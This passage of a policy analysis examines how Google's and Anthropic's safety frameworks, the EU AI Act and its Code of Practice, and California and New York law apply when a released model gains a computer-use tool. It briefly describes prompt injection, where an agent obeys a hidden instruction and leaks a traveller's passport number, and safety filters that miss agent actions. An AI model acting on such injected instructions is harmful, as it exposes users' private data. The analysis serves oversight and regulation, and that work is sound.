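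Argon also differs from the Flash models in ways that would have made their results hard to reuse. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google raised the limit on a single output from 64,000 tokens to one million. A model that can work for that long may complete tasks that a Flash model would have had to abandon. Google announced Argon on 30 September and at first offered it only to trusted cyber defenders.

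Google may not be able to reuse Argon's safety findings for later models as easily as it reused Gemini 3.1 Pro's for the Flash models. The argument for the Flash models was that Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of the critical levels and the Flash models were hardly more capable. But thezvi reports that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached various thresholds. If the reference model may already have reached a critical level, the same argument no longer works. Google must instead show that safeguards keep the risk acceptable, and it allows itself to consider how widely it will release the model and what rival models already offer.

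The two-part test has a flaw, because a case for release that rests on safeguards can fail even if the model hasn't improved. Suppose Google's filters catch dangerous requests in text but often miss them when an agent works through screenshots and clicks. Adding a computer-use tool would then undermine the case for release. But the test would not require another assessment, because the model would have no new capability and so would not meet the first condition.

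Google could also notice the problem through the post-release monitoring and safeguard testing it commits to. But for a model at or near a critical level, reassessing whenever the justification is in doubt would be safer, even if the model's capabilities haven't changed.

Anthropic's approach puts more weight on overall risk. According to frontierrisk, the company has committed to publishing Risk Reports on the overall level of risk from its models, and to seeking outside review of them under certain conditions. If such a report covers everything in use on a given date, it can include a tool added since the last report, even if there is no new model. That would be an advantage over a rule that calls for review only when there is a new version, although the tool could still go unexamined until the next report.

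### A record kept by capability

Google's cards have one entry per model, which makes it hard to follow an ability that passes from one model to another and arrives on its own date. A record organised by capability would make this easier. Here is one for computer use, filled in from Google's documents:

| Model | Tool | Date enabled | Published skill test | Source of severe-risk results | Safeguards |
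|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | Browser; phone through custom functions | 29 January 2026 | 65.1%, OSWorld-Verified | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Check of each action |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Browser, phone and desktop | 24 June 2026 | 78.4%, OSWorld-Verified | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026, plus cyber tests | Check of each action; training against hidden instructions; optional automatic stop |
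| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Same | 21 July 2026 | 33.8%, OSWorld 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026, plus cyber tests | Check of each action; optional scan |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Same | Not in the card | 47.9%, OSWorld 2.0 | Its own assessment, August 2026 | Check of each action; optional scan |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Same | Not in the card | 59.0%, OSWorld 2.0 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Check of each action; optional scan |

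The record is most useful when one entry changes, because reviewers can see which other entries are now out of date. On 24 June, the row for Gemini 3.5 Flash gained a date and new safeguards. The skill test was five weeks old and did not need repeating. The severe-risk results came from a different model, and no test through a screen had been published. The safeguards had no published results either. Reviewers could have focused on those two gaps.

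A column for the success rate of hidden instructions would be entirely blank, because Google's cards for these models don't give that figure. For the two newest models, reviewers would also want to note that the severe-risk results put 3.7 Flash above two alert thresholds, since citing only "Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026" would make the assessment seem more reassuring than it is.

Google would need similar records for hacking, biology and AI research, and each would have to cover combinations of tools. A model that is harmless with a browser or a command line alone might be dangerous with both. To keep the work manageable, reviewers could add rows only for combinations that customers can use and that could plausibly help cause severe harm.

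Customers could keep a shorter version that lists the exact model they tested, the tools they switched on and the date. On 8 October, the travel company's record would have had a row for Gemini 3.5 Flash but none for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was by then booking its flights.

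## What the law requires when a released model gains a tool

When a released model gains a tool, the law may require another review, or at least a new report, even if the developer's own framework doesn't. The European Union regulates the most capable general models for as long as they are on the market, so its rules can apply to a tool added months after release. California and New York require a public report when a developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, but it is unclear whether adding a tool is enough to make a model count as substantially modified.

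Suppose a developer sells a general model without a computer-use tool, then enables the tool without changing the weights, as Google appears to have done with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a variation, the developer also trains the model further to use the tool. Assume in both cases that the model took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and that the developer earns more than $500 million a year, so it is subject to the rules in all three places.

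### One model for life in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

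Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything its developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. A developer that adds a tool to its model or trains it further therefore does not create a new model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

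Even when the model stays the same, the developer must keep its documentation up to date for the regulator and for companies that build on the model. It must also keep assessing the model's risks, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". The Commission doesn't list those decisions. Letting a model operate customers' computers looks like one, but a developer could argue that it made the key decision earlier, when it released a model that already had the skill.

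Under the Commission's definition, products with different names can also count as one model. If Gemini 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash all came from one large pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as a single model with one continuous set of duties.

Gemini 2.5 Computer Use would probably count as part of Gemini 2.5 Pro for the same reason. The Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing chess. A model that can operate almost any website would have trouble qualifying for that exclusion, even if customers could use it only through one tool.

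Gemini 2.5 Pro was on the market before August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring such models into compliance, and the Commission applies this extension to a model's whole lifecycle. Under the definition, the computer-use version that Google released in October 2025 would probably have had the same deadline.

A different test applies to other companies that modify a model. The travel company from the first section would become the legal provider of a modified model only if it significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough threshold is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For an original trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

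The law firm Orrick likewise reads this threshold as applying only to companies other than the original developer (*EU Commission*, 2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. If the travel company only connects the model to a screen through custom functions, it uses no training compute. It may still have duties for the agent it builds, because the Act has separate rules for AI systems.

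### When the developer must update its report

The Act's duties are broad, so the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) spells out how to meet them. Under its safety chapter, a company that has signed the code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before releasing a model with systemic risk. In it, the company explains why the model's risks are acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that explanation.

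The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. One such ground is a material change in the model's capabilities or affordances, meaning what its setup allows it to do. The Code lists further post-training and "access to additional tools" among the ways this can happen.

The Code lists computer use among a model's capabilities and access to tools among its affordances, which matches the difference between a trained skill and a tool. Enabling a tool without further training changes the model's affordances, while also training the model probably changes its capabilities too.

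The wording leaves room for two readings when the weights stay the same:

- On the narrow reading, the developer needs to update the report only if the tool weakens its case for accepting the risks. If testers already had the model operate a screen when they looked for severe risks, the official tool may add little.
- On the broad reading, a material change in what the model can reach is itself one of the listed grounds. The developer must then update the report even if it expects to reach the same conclusion.

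The broad reading fits the text somewhat better, because the Code presents a material change as an example of sufficient grounds, not as something to weigh afterwards. But the change must be material on either reading, and the Code gives no numerical threshold for materiality. A developer that had already tested the model through a screen, with good results, could reasonably treat the new tool as a minor change, but one that had never run such tests would have a weak argument for not updating the report.

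When a deliberate change requires an update, the developer must finish the update and a full risk assessment before it offers the change to customers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the Code as requiring the risk process before a significant update to an existing model. The developer can reuse the parts of its earlier assessment that still apply, so a biology test that doesn't involve using a screen may not need repeating.

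Two other rules could apply to a tool that this one does not cover. First, the developer must run lighter tests throughout a model's life at "trigger points" that it defines itself. It may define them by affordances, so it could make every new tool a trigger. Second, it must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if nothing has changed, but a new tool changes the model's affordances, so that exception would no longer apply. Other exceptions might still apply, for instance if the developer is about to release a more capable model.

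Outsiders may not see any of this, because Model Reports go to the AI Office and a company has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. So readers can't tell from Google's unchanged May card for Gemini 3.5 Flash whether Google sent the regulator anything about the June tool.

The Code also leaves out most of the everyday harm that a computer-use agent can do. It specifies four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. A developer must look for other systemic risks, but an agent that follows a hidden instruction and sends out one traveller's passport number is unlikely to count as one. A company could follow the Code closely and never publish how often prompt injection succeeds.

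### Relying on the assessment of a similar model

The European Commission's Code also lets a developer rely on an earlier model's results, but with stricter conditions than Google's own test. The earlier model, a "safe reference model", must usually have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have its report. (Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also qualify.) The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

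1. The developer foresees no materially different way for that risk to arise.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, including in tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

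A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside testers, six-monthly updates or a published summary. But the developer must still carry out its own assessment and explain to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions.

The second condition could be hard to meet, as Gemini 3.6 Flash shows. The model scored 21 points higher than its reference model on MLE-Bench, a gain that is hard to call minor. The gain would be relevant because the Code counts a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Google would have had to show that it didn't matter for the risk being assessed. The Code applies the conditions to each risk separately, so the same model might still meet them for weapons risks.

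A developer that adds only a tool could try to use the same model without the tool as its reference, because the Code treats versions with different tools as versions of one model and compares single versions with each other. The new version should then be tested with its tool switched on, since the Code requires benchmark runs to follow its rules on realistic testing. If testers left the tool off, the two versions would get the same scores because their weights are identical.

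Even if the two versions score equally, the tool is a known difference between them, so the third condition still applies. The developer would have to explain why screen control doesn't materially increase the risk. That may be easy for help with designing a pathogen, where knowledge matters most, but it would be harder for an attack that depends on opening accounts across many websites. Further training makes the comparison even harder because it can also raise the scores.

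### Testing with the tools people will use

The testing rules in the European Commission's Code are directly relevant to the gap in Google's and OpenAI's published assessments. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about. They must also match the way people are likely to use the model, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". To judge what is likely, the developer must consider its planned products and known uses of similar models that it can't rule out for its own.

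Both considerations applied to Gemini 3.5 Flash when Google released it in May 2026. Google was probably already planning the computer-use tool it launched five weeks later, and the Gemini 3 Flash preview had one. Under the Code, a severe-risk assessment in May should have covered the model with such a tool. If it did, the June launch needed little further testing.

The word "equivalent" is open to interpretation. The command line in OpenAI's hacking tests of GPT-5.4 is probably at least equivalent to screen control for breaking into a server, but not for signing up with cloud companies through their websites. A developer could therefore use the same tests for two risks and meet the rule for only one.

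The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of test. The gap between the release of Gemini 3.5 Flash and the launch of its tool was long enough for that. A company that trains a model further and wants to release it within days would find this much harder to meet, unless it tested a near-final version.

### What the Commission can enforce

The AI Act binds every developer that sells a covered model in the EU, while the Code is voluntary. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a company that signs the Code can expect the regulator to focus on whether it follows it, and the Commission may reduce a fine based on what the company has done under the Code. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. It may also get more questions from the AI Office,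 including about changes to its models after release.

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties on general models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to:

- demand information from developers
- test models itself
- order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

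For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion.

Google added its tool to Gemini 3.5 Flash 39 days before these powers began. The duties already applied, and the Commission had announced that from August it would enforce them against any company not yet fully compliant. If Google missed a required update in June and still hadn't made it by August, the Commission could therefore take action, although only Google and the Commission may know whether an update was missing.

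### California and a "substantially modified version"

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

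The law doesn't define "substantially modified". There are good arguments on both sides about whether a tool alone is enough.

The argument against counting a new tool as a modification starts with the law's definition of a frontier model. The definition is based on the computing power used to train the model, including any used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". That suggests a modification means changing the model through training. Elsewhere, the law lists modifying a model and combining it with other software as separate activities, and a computer-use tool is largely other software.

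An older California law on training data supports the same reading. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) summarises that law as applying to a substantial modification of a generative AI "system or service". Legislators could have used this broader wording in SB 53, but they referred to a version of a model instead.

The arguments for including a tool come from other parts of SB 53. The law defines an AI model as a "system" whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", and a tool that clicks and types greatly extends that influence. A new tool may also change the intended uses and restrictions that the report must describe. Courts must also read SB 53 liberally in line with its purposes, which include giving the public timely information about risks.

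The narrower reading fits the wording better, so adding a tool probably doesn't require a new report by default. But a large developer partly decides this itself, because its published safety framework must describe how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to require a report, and the law requires the company to follow its own framework. A company whose framework counts any tool for acting on a computer has to publish a report for the tool alone, while a company that counts only retraining probably doesn't.

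Further training is clearly a modification, but it may not be a substantial one. A short round that raises a screen-control score by two points might not qualify, while training that turns a weak agent into a reliable one probably would. A developer could apply the test it already uses to decide when to reassess a model, but the law doesn't require that or set a minimum standard for how the developer defines "substantial."

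Even when SB 53 requires a report, it may not require new tests. The large developer has to summarise the assessments it made under its own framework. If that framework allowed it to rely on an older model's results, the report could consist mainly of an explanation for doing so. SB 53 has no equivalent of the Code's three conditions for a similar model or the Code's rule on testing with expected tools.

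Other duties continue whether or not the tool triggers a report. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. The developer must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. If staff use an agent with the new tool before customers do, its risks could appear first in these summaries, which the public wouldn't see.

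Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. From 2027, a state department will recommend changes each year to three of the law's definitions, but it does not have to review the definition of "substantially modified."

### New York's version

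New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed it in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The original did not require a transparency report, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law adds one modelled on California's, which is likewise required for a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

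The arguments about a tool alone are therefore likely to be similar. Cooley also reports that New York copied its safety framework requirements from California. If it also copied the clause on substantial modification, large developers will describe their own test in New York too.

New York has an easier way to settle whether a new tool makes a model substantially modified. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a reference entry for the insurance industry, notes that an office in the state's financial regulator can adopt rules to implement the law, and such a rule could answer the question. Many developers would rather publish one report for the whole country, so a clear answer in New York might also affect what they do in California.

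The maximum penalty under New York's RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York's law imposes no duty on a customer that adds the tool, because it does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The travel company could connect a model to its own screen-control software without publishing anything. In the EU, the original developer could still have to update its Model Report if it has signed the Code and the tool materially changes how people use the model.

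### The two cases compared

| Rules | Tool enabled, weights unchanged | Tool enabled after further training |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (binding), as the Commission interprets it | Same model. The developer must keep documentation current and continue assessing risks. Whether the launch calls for a thorough new assessment is open. | Same model and same duties, with a stronger case for a thorough new assessment. |
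| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Update the Model Report before launch if the tool materially undermines the case for accepting the risks. Earlier tests with equivalent tools may make this unnecessary. | The same rule, but an update is more likely because the model's capabilities may have changed too. |
| California's SB 53 (binding) | Probably no new public report, unless the developer's own framework treats a tool as a substantial modification. | New public report if the change is substantial under the developer's framework. |
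| New York's RAISE Act (binding from 1 January 2027) | Probably the same as in California, unless the state adopts a rule that includes tools. | New public report if the change is substantial. The state could adopt a rule defining this. |
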